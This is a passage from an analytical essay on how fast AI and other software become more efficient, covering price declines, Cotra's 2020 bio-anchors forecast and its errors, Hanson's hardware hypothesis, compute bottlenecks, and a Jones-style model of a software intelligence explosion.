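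Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed at a much faster rate, about fourfold a year in 2025. That rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, which Byrnes finds impossible to believe and attributes partly to double counting. Suppose a company's training runs use 60 percent of its chips' capacity, that share drops to 40 percent when the company buys more chips, and its engineers then restore it to 60. The engineers have made training 1.5 times faster, but multiplying that gain by the growth in chips counts the same capacity twice. Published training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30 and 55 percent of capacity with no steady rise, which supports Byrnes on this point. But as another commenter noted, Amodei was describing the current rate and may think it was slower before.

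With hardware gains excluded, the small-scale evidence is fairly consistent. The computation needed halved every 16 months in Byrnes's account, every 18 months in the experiment with designs and data, and every 16 to 18 months in the speedrun's extended record. These figures aren't independent, because all three start from GPT-2. The rate of improvement is close to that of image classifiers and more than twice that of Koch and colleagues' mixed integer solvers. Studies that include larger models give much shorter halving times of three to eight months, but no experiment has yet tested these estimates at that scale.

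### The falling price of running a model

Companies publish what they charge for inference, so there is far more data on prices than on training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark result fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate efficiency, they looked only at open models, which many competing companies can host, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75, which corresponds to halving times of 4 to 19 months.

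Other estimates of the fall in price vary widely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed score has fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. The cost of reaching that score fell 750-fold, much faster than the average, from 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3-mini in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents just under 18 months later.

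A price also depends on the cost of chips and electricity, how fully the provider uses its machines, and its profit margin. A company can cut prices to win customers without changing the model. Hardware and competition could therefore account for much of the difference between Roodman's 13-fold gain and the threefold gain in *The Price of Progress*, though the two studies also cover different benchmarks and years.

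The measured decline in prices also depends on how they are averaged. Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by only about half each year. The price of the same model fell about 10 percent a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models produce so many more tokens. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly rate of decline changed by two-thirds.

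*The Price of Progress* estimates that running the leading models became 3 to 18 times more expensive for customers each year, because the models grew and reasoned for longer. Efficiency at any fixed level of performance could still have improved rapidly over the same period.

The threefold yearly gain for inference is about the same as the 2024 estimate for training, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the agreement as support for both. Byrnes considers it a coincidence, arguing that the training estimate mostly reflects the growing advantage of the Transformer and the inference estimate mostly reflects distillation. A commenter objected that distillation should give only one improvement. Byrnes replied that a better large model also makes a better teacher. For example, a developer might need 100 billion parameters to reach some score by imitating one year's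 best model, but only 40 billion by imitating its successor.

If Byrnes is right, the price of running small models falls because companies keep spending more on training large ones. The rate of that decline would then be a poor match for the solver records, although both track the resources needed to get an answer. A new version of a solver has no such training to draw on, so its speedup has to come from the program itself.

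## A 2020 forecast that borrowed its rates from other fields

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, needed a rate of efficiency progress for an AI forecast. Nobody had yet measured one for language models, so she started from the rates for image classifiers and solvers, and from Grace's survey. Later estimates let us check how well rates from other fields worked for her forecast.

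### How the forecast worked

Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. She first estimated how much computation this would take with 2020 methods, using six guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. Three start from the computation a human brain does while working, and differ in how long a task the model must complete before it gets feedback. The other three start from a brain's computation over one lifetime, the amount of information in the human genome, and the computation done by all animal brains during evolution. Cotra then projected how quickly cheaper chips and larger budgets would raise the amount of computation a developer could buy, and how quickly better methods would lower the amount required. The forecast date is when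 the amount a developer could buy reaches the amount required.

Epoch AI explains that Cotra divided 90 percent of the weight among the six anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that they were all far too low. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) gives the resulting odds as 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

### The rates Cotra borrowed, and why she slowed them

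Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reprints the passage in which Cotra chose her rates. She began with three figures:

- 16 months for image classifiers, from Hernandez and Brown
- 13 months for mixed integer solvers, from the same paper
- 13 to 36 months for Grace's six fields, as summarised by Paul Christiano

Cotra hadn't examined Grace's survey in detail. It was mostly about other kinds of software, and its results were hard to convert into halving times. Christiano's range roughly fits Grace's main finding, that algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, this finding implies halving times of 18 to 36 months. But the halving times for the survey's SAT contests were 5 to 14 years, so the range leaves out one of Grace's best-documented fields.

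She then lowered these rates for two reasons. First, large groups of researchers had worked directly on the measured tasks, which were narrow and had clear scores. But nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could not tune methods for one, and the compute needed to train it would fall only as a by-product of other work. Second, halving that compute might take progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

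The table shows what she assumed for each anchor. The last column gives the approximate limit she set on the total gain after 2020.

| Anchor | Weight | Training computation needed in 2020 (FLOP, median) | Halving time | Largest total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100 |
| Brain, short tasks | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000 |
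| Brain, medium tasks | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000 |
| Brain, long tasks | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000 |

The limits matter as well as the rates. If the computation needed halved every eight months, efficiency would improve a hundredfold in about four and a half years.

Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the slowing, and that she had spent less time on efficiency than on any other main part of the model. When she released the draft, she also warned that its estimates were "very much in flux". *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a 2022 critique, disputes her figures for hardware prices, efficiency and spending, and notes how little time she had spent on them.

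### The later comparison

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions behind this kind of forecast with newer estimates from Epoch AI. According to Alexander, Cotra assumed efficiency would grow about 1.3-fold a year, a halving time of 2.6 years, while the newer estimate was threefold a year, a halving time of under eight months. Alexander thinks she was close on spending and chip prices, and that the efficiency rate caused most of the error.

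Crox updated Tom Davidson's 2023 model rather than Cotra's. Davidson's model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. In his version, AI could do all economically valuable work by about 2040, and Crox's update moved this date to about 2030.

Alexander attributes the new date to Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made two changes. The new growth rates brought the date forward only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already do 1 to 10 percent of AI research tasks.

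Efficiency was also only part of the change in growth rates. Davidson had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Crox raised this to about 12-fold. Annual growth in physical compute went from roughly 1.9-fold to at least fourfold, so efficiency accounts for slightly more than half of the correction on a logarithmic scale. In Davidson's model, the efficiency rate therefore explains perhaps three of the ten years.

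Nobody can check the headline date of 2052 yet. Alexander says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

### How much of the error came from borrowing

Small differences in halving time compound quickly. The next table gives the gain over five years at each rate. The last column simplifies the forecast by assuming constant growth and no limit on the total gain. It shows how long developers would take to close a trillionfold gap in effective compute, roughly the gap Alexander describes, if physical compute grew 1.9-fold a year.

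| Rate | Halving time | Gain in five years | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, brain anchor with short tasks | 3 years | 3 | 32 |
| Cotra, brain anchor with medium tasks | 2 years | 6 | 28 |
| Image classifiers | 16 months | 13 | 24 |
| Mixed integer solvers | 13 months | 25 | 22 |
| Language models (2024 estimate) | 8 months | 180 | 16 |

If the true halving time is eight months, efficiency doubled 7.5 times in five years. A three-year halving time gives 1.7 doublings, which is 5.8 too few. Using the image classifier rate unchanged would have recovered 2.1 of those, so slowing the rate caused about 36 percent of the error and borrowing it caused the other 64 percent. If she started from the solver rate instead, each caused about half. For the anchors with a two-year halving time, slowing the rate caused less of the error, about a quarter if she started from image classifiers.

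The slowing looks worse when measured in years. Cotra would have done better to use the borrowed rates without slowing them. The 16-month rate would have cut the simplified forecast from 32 years to 24, halfway to the 16 years that the language model rate gives.

That verdict depends on the eight-month figure, which was estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023. Most of that period came before the forecast, so the figure is a poor measure of progress afterwards. Other estimates for language models would change the verdict. The experiments on small models gave a halving time of about 18 months, or a tenfold gain in five years. By that standard the image classifier rate was almost right, and the forecast's error came entirely from slowing it. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year would mean a 100,000-fold gain over five years, far more than any of the borrowed rates would give. If Whitfill's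 rough correction for differences between laboratories is right, the gain was less than twofold and even Cotra's slowed rates were too fast.

### Halving times across the fields

Cotra used only a few of the records now available, and some of the others didn't exist at the time. The table lists the halving times covered so far.

| Field | Halving time | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Office | None (efficiency fell) | One test of the 2000 and 2007 versions |
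| Compilers | 15 to 75 years | Speed of the compiled programs |
| SAT solvers | 4.5 to 14 years | Contests and the time leap challenge |
| Textbook algorithms | 2.8 to 5 years | Median family, for a billion and a million items |
| Linear programming solvers | 16 months to 6.3 years | 1988 to 2004, and 2001 to 2020 |
| Mixed integer solvers | 13 to 54 months | Four studies |
| Chess engines without neural networks | 45 months | Fritz and Stockfish 8, at the 1995 level of play |
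| Chess engines with neural networks | 9 to 22 months | Stockfish, 2021 to 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 to 24 months | Amount of practice needed, not computation |
| Image classifiers | 9 to 16 months | Two studies |
| Translation, Go and Dota 2 | 25 days to 6 months | Single pairs of systems |
| Small language models | 10 to 18 months | Progress since GPT-2 |
| Larger language models, training | 3 to 8 months | Published results |
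| Language models, inference | About 7 months | Prices, with hardware gains removed |

According to estimates from published results, language models have improved faster than any of the older fields as a whole. Only the fastest 14 percent of textbook families improved faster, and their rates come from rare jumps. According to the estimates for small models, language models' rate of improvement is near the fast end of the older records, close to the rates for Bixby's solvers and recent versions of Stockfish. We therefore can't tell from the evidence on language models whether their rate is outside the range of other software.

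Cotra's starting figures also came from the fast end. Bixby's 13 months is the fastest of the four mixed integer records. A forecaster with the whole table might have preferred the 43 months from Koch and colleagues or the 45 months for chess engines without neural networks, since both come from more careful comparisons. The predicted gain over five years would then have been less than threefold, slightly below what Cotra's slowest common assumption gives. If the eight-month figure is right, relying on these more careful comparisons would have made the forecast less accurate.

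One missed forecast is weak evidence about whether rates borrowed from other fields can predict efficiency gains. Cotra chose particular records, adjusted them by judgement and applied them to a model that nobody had built. Another forecaster could have borrowed from the same fields and predicted almost any gain from none to 25-fold.

### Easy and hard targets

Alexander attributes the miss to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Measured progress can be about ten times faster on hard tasks, such as matching the most advanced models.

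The two image classifier studies give this mixed support, since the measured rate rose steeply for harder targets in one but barely changed in the other.

Solvers are a better example. The speedups of CPLEX between 1997 and 2002 imply that solving time had a halving time of about 17 months on average, but under 7 months on the problems that had taken the old version longest. These are close to the halving times of 16 months for AlexNet and 8 months for language models.

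Some of that closeness must be luck. The period includes CPLEX's exceptional 1998 release, and choosing the problems on which the old version was slowest exaggerates the improvement. But speedups were also much greater for large linear programming models than for the average one, and improvements in textbook algorithms save more computation on larger inputs. If Alexander is right, Cotra's mistake was applying a rate for easy problems to a hard one, which she could also have done within a single field.

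However, this explanation is hard to use in advance. Someone forecasting in 2020 would have had to decide which problems were as hard for solvers as transformative AI is for neural networks, and I know of no agreed measure for this.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method, regardless of the rates used. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AI would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. He thinks the brain's computation is no better a guide than its 20-watt power use, because a machine would use both computation and power differently.

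The approach also had a poor track record. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for 2010. Yudkowsky notes that Moravec was only two years off on when supercomputers would reach the required speed, but human-level AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's halving time to the past. If the computation needed to reach a given result halves every two to three years, 2017 methods should have matched GPT-2 with about twice as much computation, and 2006 methods should have matched any 2021 result with about 50 times as much. He found this absurd, since in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers.

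Later experiments support him on the first example. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed up to 29 times as much computation as a modern Transformer, even at scales far below GPT-2's. Assuming a faster rate wouldn't fix the second example. With an eight-month halving time, the methods of 2006 would need about six million times as much computation to match the results of 2021, but they might not match them with any amount.

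In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Mark Xu suggested how a trend could stay steady despite this. Xu proposed that each algorithm benefits from more computation only within a certain range, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. A halving time would then describe a field that keeps switching to better algorithms, and would not imply that the old ones could catch up. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, doubted that the trend would stay smooth across very different algorithms.

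The same difficulty arises in older software. SAT solvers without clause learning solved very few problems even on a computer twenty years newer, and chess engines from the 1990s could barely match those of 2015 even with extra computation. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust halving times over long periods in any field, but it doesn't show that neural networks differ from other software.

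Cotra partly answered the wider objection. She argued that once the route she described became affordable, someone would probably have taken it or found a cheaper one, so her forecast didn't require developers to follow that route. Yudkowsky replied that the route might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

That suspicion turned out to be wrong. Alexander finds that the scaling trends have mostly held, with no change of method large enough to break them. But he also thinks Yudkowsky had good reasons to expect AI well before 2050, since either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would look for better ones and find them.

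Alexander also endorses a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Cotra's model used fixed values for rates that were uncertain and could change. Using ranges would have made the forecast less certain, but ranges based on solver progress might still have been too narrow. The four mixed integer studies imply five-year gains of 2-fold to 25-fold, far below the 180-fold gain in the 2024 estimate for language models.

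## Whether faster hardware drives progress in every field

Progress in solvers and chess engines depended partly on computers getting faster, so a forecaster who applies their rate of progress to neural networks assumes that hardware will keep improving in a similar way. If faster computers help researchers find better algorithms in every field, neural networks share at least that dependence with older software, even if they improve at a different speed.

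### Hanson's puzzle

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson read a draft of Grace's survey and found it odd that algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate well within a factor of two of the rate for hardware. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and almost nothing else in wide use had improved that fast. Hardware and algorithms also come from very different kinds of work. Huge companies develop chips through large, tightly coordinated research programmes, while Hanson pictured algorithms as the work of many small artisans who copy each other and mostly keep to their own special problem.

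He considered four possible common causes. Hardware and algorithms are both digital, which makes formal reasoning easier, but many other digital technologies improve slowly. Hardware and algorithm developers both use software tools, but the tools get little credit in accounts of their work. Better algorithms might drive chip design, but that wasn't what he had heard. He favoured the fourth explanation, that better hardware drives better algorithms, because it roughly fitted what he knew of how people design algorithms.

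Faster hardware could drive progress in algorithms in two ways. Researchers always have plenty of decent ideas, and a faster machine lets them try more. Hanson later added that researchers may already know a better algorithm that is useless on a small machine, because it does a lot of extra work before its savings begin. He argued that if hardware is the cause, governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, and self-improving software is less likely to make huge gains.

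Algorithms kept pace with hardware mainly in the fields that people had chosen to write about, so there is less of a coincidence to explain than there seemed to be in 2013. Hanson's evidence included the 43-million-fold speedup in production planning, which is an extreme case. The median family of textbook algorithms that Sherry and Thompson studied improved only about half as fast as hardware on problems with a million items, and compilers improved even more slowly.

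### Serial and parallel algorithms since 2013

From this explanation Hanson predicted that serial algorithms, which run one step at a time, would improve more slowly because single processors had almost stopped getting faster. He expected parallel algorithms, which use many processors, to keep improving at the same pace until power limits slow parallel hardware. The predicted slowdown in parallel algorithms can't be tested yet, because the world's stock of AI chips still grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

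Linear programming fits Hanson's prediction best. The standard methods almost stopped improving after 2004, about when processor clock speeds stopped rising. Progress resumed with first-order methods, which run well on graphics processors. But the slowdown began nine years before Hanson wrote, so only the later progress tests his prediction.

Other fields fit the prediction less well. Gurobi's mixed integer solver became 16 times faster between 2009 and 2012, well after clock speeds had stalled, though newer solvers can also use several processor cores. Discoveries of faster textbook algorithms became rarer after the 1970s, about three decades too early for the hardware slowdown to be the reason. Chess engines run on ordinary processors, and the computation they needed halved every 45 months between 1995 and 2016 but every 9 to 22 months after 2021. This faster progress may still fit the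 prediction, because Stockfish's developers now train its neural network on graphics processors. Neural networks are highly parallel and have improved quickly, but nobody measured their efficiency progress before 2012, so there is no earlier rate to compare.

The prediction also depends on how hardware helps. A serial program needs a fast processor to run quickly, but its developers can test it on a thousand slow ones at once. Stockfish's test games, for example, can run on separate machines. So if hardware helps mainly by letting researchers try more ideas, serial algorithms should keep improving as long as total computing power gets cheaper. They should slow down only if progress consists of known ideas that need a faster processor. The mixed record is therefore evidence that progress doesn't generally depend on such ideas, but it is only weak evidence about the benefit of trying more ideas.

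### Computing power and performance in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured how closely performance has followed computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. Computing power "explains" the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

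| Field | Data | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 results, 1957 to 2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 results since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather | US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 systems | 6.7 points on a scale of 100 | 87% |
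| Oil exploration | BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The quality of the data varies widely. The weather records are long and consistent, and show the error of three-day forecasts falling from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 publications and could extract computing figures from only five. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped two for lack of data and a third, Chevron, because its recorded success rate kept jumping between zero and 100 percent.

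The BP result also depends on separating two large trends. At a fixed level of computing, drilling gets harder by an estimated 14 percentage points a year as companies use up the easy sites. BP's computing power grew by about 70 percent a year, which by the same estimates added about 10 points a year. Because both trends cover the same years, a small error in estimating one would considerably change the estimate of the other.

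In all five fields, each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same gain as the one before, so steady progress required exponential growth in computing. Thompson and colleagues expect the same pattern in other fields, because many use similar techniques, such as deeper searches and finer approximations. Weather forecasters, for instance, need about eight times the computation to double a model's resolution.

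### Why the correlation doesn't settle the cause

Computing power rose in all five fields, but so did much else, including the stock of published ideas. The slope of a straight line fitted to computing power includes the effects of everything that rose alongside it. In chess, computing power grew by 38 percent a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year. Grace used tests of how much a faster machine improves the same program, and attributed only about half of the progress in chess to hardware. Thompson and colleagues also measured chess computing power in positions examined per second, which also rises when programmers write faster code.

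One way to remove a shared trend is to compare changes instead of levels, which tests whether performance rose most when computing power rose most. Thompson and colleagues do this for each field in an appendix. The share of variation in performance that computing power explains falls from 88 to 3 percent for chess, from 49 to 24 percent for Go and from 85 to 18 percent for oil. For weather, it falls to 37 percent for three-day forecasts and to 8 percent or less for longer ones. Only protein folding keeps a high share, and that result is based on four data points. Thompson and colleagues write that every area still shows a statistically significant relationship, but the chess result isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level.

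This test is strict, perhaps too strict, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. The chess version also uses 82 changes, while the main analysis used 31 results, so the two figures don't come from the same data. Still, most of the strong correlations clearly come from the long upward trends.

Thompson and colleagues base their case for cause on other evidence. Engineers in these fields run experiments before they buy computers. The US weather agency, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger machines, which would be strange if the machines didn't help. (They concede that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when spending on chess computers fell.)

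That is good evidence that more computing power improves performance, but Hanson's hypothesis is that faster hardware leads people to *discover* better algorithms, which would show up as efficiency progress. A weather agency that runs the same model at a finer resolution gets a better forecast without any new algorithm. Thompson and colleagues count computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to exploit it, so their shares don't separate the two.

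### Large problems and large experiments

A method can depend on computing power because it helps only on large problems. This holds for textbook algorithms, linear programming solvers, chess engines and the Transformer. Christiano wanted to measure the effect in chess engines, and Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM.

Research can also depend on computing power when testing ideas requires large machines, and fields differ more in this respect. Researchers can use a formula to calculate a sorting method's advantage at any input size. Developers of solvers and chess engines have no such formula for practical speed, but each full-scale test is just one ordinary use of the program, such as a single game. They need a great many tests, which they can spread over ordinary computers. A full-scale test of a new way to train a language model is an entire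 training run, which can cost as much as the finished product.

AI companies use a lot of compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. But companies choose how much compute to use, and they might make nearly the same progress with less.

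*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation that went into developing each one. Half of them would have been possible even if every developer had been limited to eight H100 graphics processors, or to the number of operations used to train GPT-2. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. The computation used in leading training runs grew about fourfold a year, so these experiments were shrinking relative to the models they were meant to improve.

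The NanoGPT speedrun, which produced Muon, also uses eight H100s, so some ideas that work in large models come from small machines. But Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, and the half that needed more computation may have mattered more. The count also covers only the development of each idea, and a company may still want a large test before it risks an expensive training run on someone else's small-scale result.

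Some ideas may show no benefit on a small model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the examples of training on people's judgements of a model's answers and training a model to reason at length. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but they probably matter a great deal for models the size of GPT-4.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

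If experiments limit progress, hiring more researchers without buying more chips should help very little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. Researchers and compute can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other if σ is below 1. At zero, a company needs them in fixed proportions.

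Their first version treats research compute as a plain quantity of operations:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. What counts is then the number of such experiments a company can afford, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This adds a term:

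ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + constant

The two versions give opposite answers.

| Data used | σ, plain compute | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions disagree because operations became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. In the first version, which uses the price of an operation, companies were switching to the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could replace researchers. The second version uses the price of a large experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models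 grew so fast. In that version, companies were spending more on the input whose price was rising, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu say that their results are qualitatively similar in every check, but a different price calculation lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That moves it below the dividing line of 1, though 1 is still within the new estimate's margin of error. In the second version, most estimates are slightly negative, which is impossible in their model, though they are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

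The data on research compute are the bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu had one figure, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts experiments at nine times final training, which suggests that even that figure is uncertain. Because the ratio is constant, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, so the second estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute. It doesn't reflect how many large experiments the companies ran, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong for that reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they helped write, calls their findings inconclusive.

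Even a reliable estimate wouldn't be enough to compare AI with other software, because all four companies work on AI. The comparison would also require the same estimate for developers of solvers or chess engines.

A low σ would limit a software intelligence explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought considers σ = 0.7, a published estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research had the same σ, and labour and compute had equal weight, unlimited brilliant researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold on fixed hardware. Forethought doubts that the estimate applies to AI research, because such studies often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and automated research could change it many thousandfold.

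### Cheaper and smaller experiments

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson says a key disagreement is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, researchers can avoid most large experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites GPT-4 as evidence, because OpenAI predicted some of the model's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

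Choosing between two designs is harder than making such a prediction about one model, because the design that does better at small scale may fall behind at larger scale. Researchers can sometimes predict this. The Transformer's steeper improvement was already measurable in runs of less than 10¹⁷ operations, which would take a modern graphics processor a few minutes. A laboratory could find such an advantage with little compute by comparing how fast designs improve with scale, and not just how well they do at one size, but it couldn't find an ability that small models lack altogether.

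Efficiency gains also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can train twice as many such models. A sceptic can answer that companies use the saving to build better models, so the number of experiments near the size of the largest model stays the same. That number also stays the same in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because the efficiency gain cancels out.

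Forethought replies that if progress had depended on experiments as large as the largest training runs, it should have slowed over the past decade. Those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer experiments of that size were possible. Forethought sees no sign of a slowdown.

This is a good argument against the strictest version of the limit, but the historical evidence for it is ambiguous. The Transformer's growing advantage in larger training runs could have hidden a slowdown in research. Total experiment compute also grew throughout the decade, so the period can't show what would happen if that growth stopped. Forethought itself says each increase in hardware may have given researchers new easy improvements to find at the larger scale, and fixed hardware would end that supply.

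### A difference in degree or in kind

A smaller computing budget might slow research in every field but slow machine learning more, in which case machine learning differs from other fields only in degree. The difference would be one of kind if, below some budget, machine learning researchers could no longer tell good ideas from bad ones, however many people worked on the problem, while researchers in other fields still could.

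*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests randomly assigning computing budgets to AI researchers and comparing how much they improve their models. Running the same trial with SAT solver developers would provide the missing comparison with another kind of software. If a tenfold cut in computing budgets halved progress in machine learning and reduced it by a quarter in solvers, the two fields would differ in degree. If machine learning progress almost stopped and extra researchers didn't restore it, that would suggest a difference in kind.

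A second test would rank several dozen proposed changes at increasing scales. Even for solvers, the rankings would not agree perfectly, since results on small problems can badly understate the gain on large ones. Neural networks would differ in kind from solvers only if the small-scale ranking were nearly useless for neural networks but still useful for solvers.

Muon and the half of Barnett's innovations that needed little computation suggest a difference in degree. Reasoning training is the best candidate for a difference in kind, if its value really doesn't show in small models. Finding out how often that happens would require testing ideas at the largest scale even when they look unpromising in small models, and only a handful of companies can afford even one such run.

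## How much research effort each gain costs

A halving time doesn't show how much research each gain took. If solvers and neural networks both became twice as efficient every year, they would have the same halving time. But if the number of solver researchers grew by 5 percent a year while the number of AI researchers doubled, each doubling in efficiency would take 5 percent more work than the last in solvers and twice as much in AI.

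The difference matters most for forecasts of what happens when AI systems take over AI research. Research effort could then grow much faster than any company can hire people, and the outcome would depend on how much progress the extra effort produces. AI companies publish little about their research effort, so forecasters have used chess engines, solvers and textbook algorithms for estimates. Evidence from other software matters more here than in forecasts of the speed of progress, because AI now has its own records of speed.

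### The Jones model

Most of these forecasters use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is the research effort at a given time, such as the number of researchers. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

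The exponent β describes how gains get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

If β is 0, a given effort produces the same percentage gain every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles.

Growth stays steady only if rising effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty. This happens when β times the growth rate of efficiency equals λ times the growth rate of effort, so

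r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If r is 2, a field that doubles its research effort every two years doubles its efficiency every year. In steady growth, cumulative effort rises at the same rate as current effort, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

Researchers can estimate r from two growth rates, which is much easier than estimating λ and β separately. Ho and Whitfill note that earlier attempts to estimate them separately produced values of λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress.

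### If AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. When the systems become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so research effort is proportional to efficiency. Substituting E = c × A into the equation, where c depends on the number of chips, gives

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each gain in efficiency speeds up the next, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows down, and if r is exactly 1, it continues at a constant rate.

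Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, which takes two months and makes room for a second AI researcher. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If those two doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If this pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

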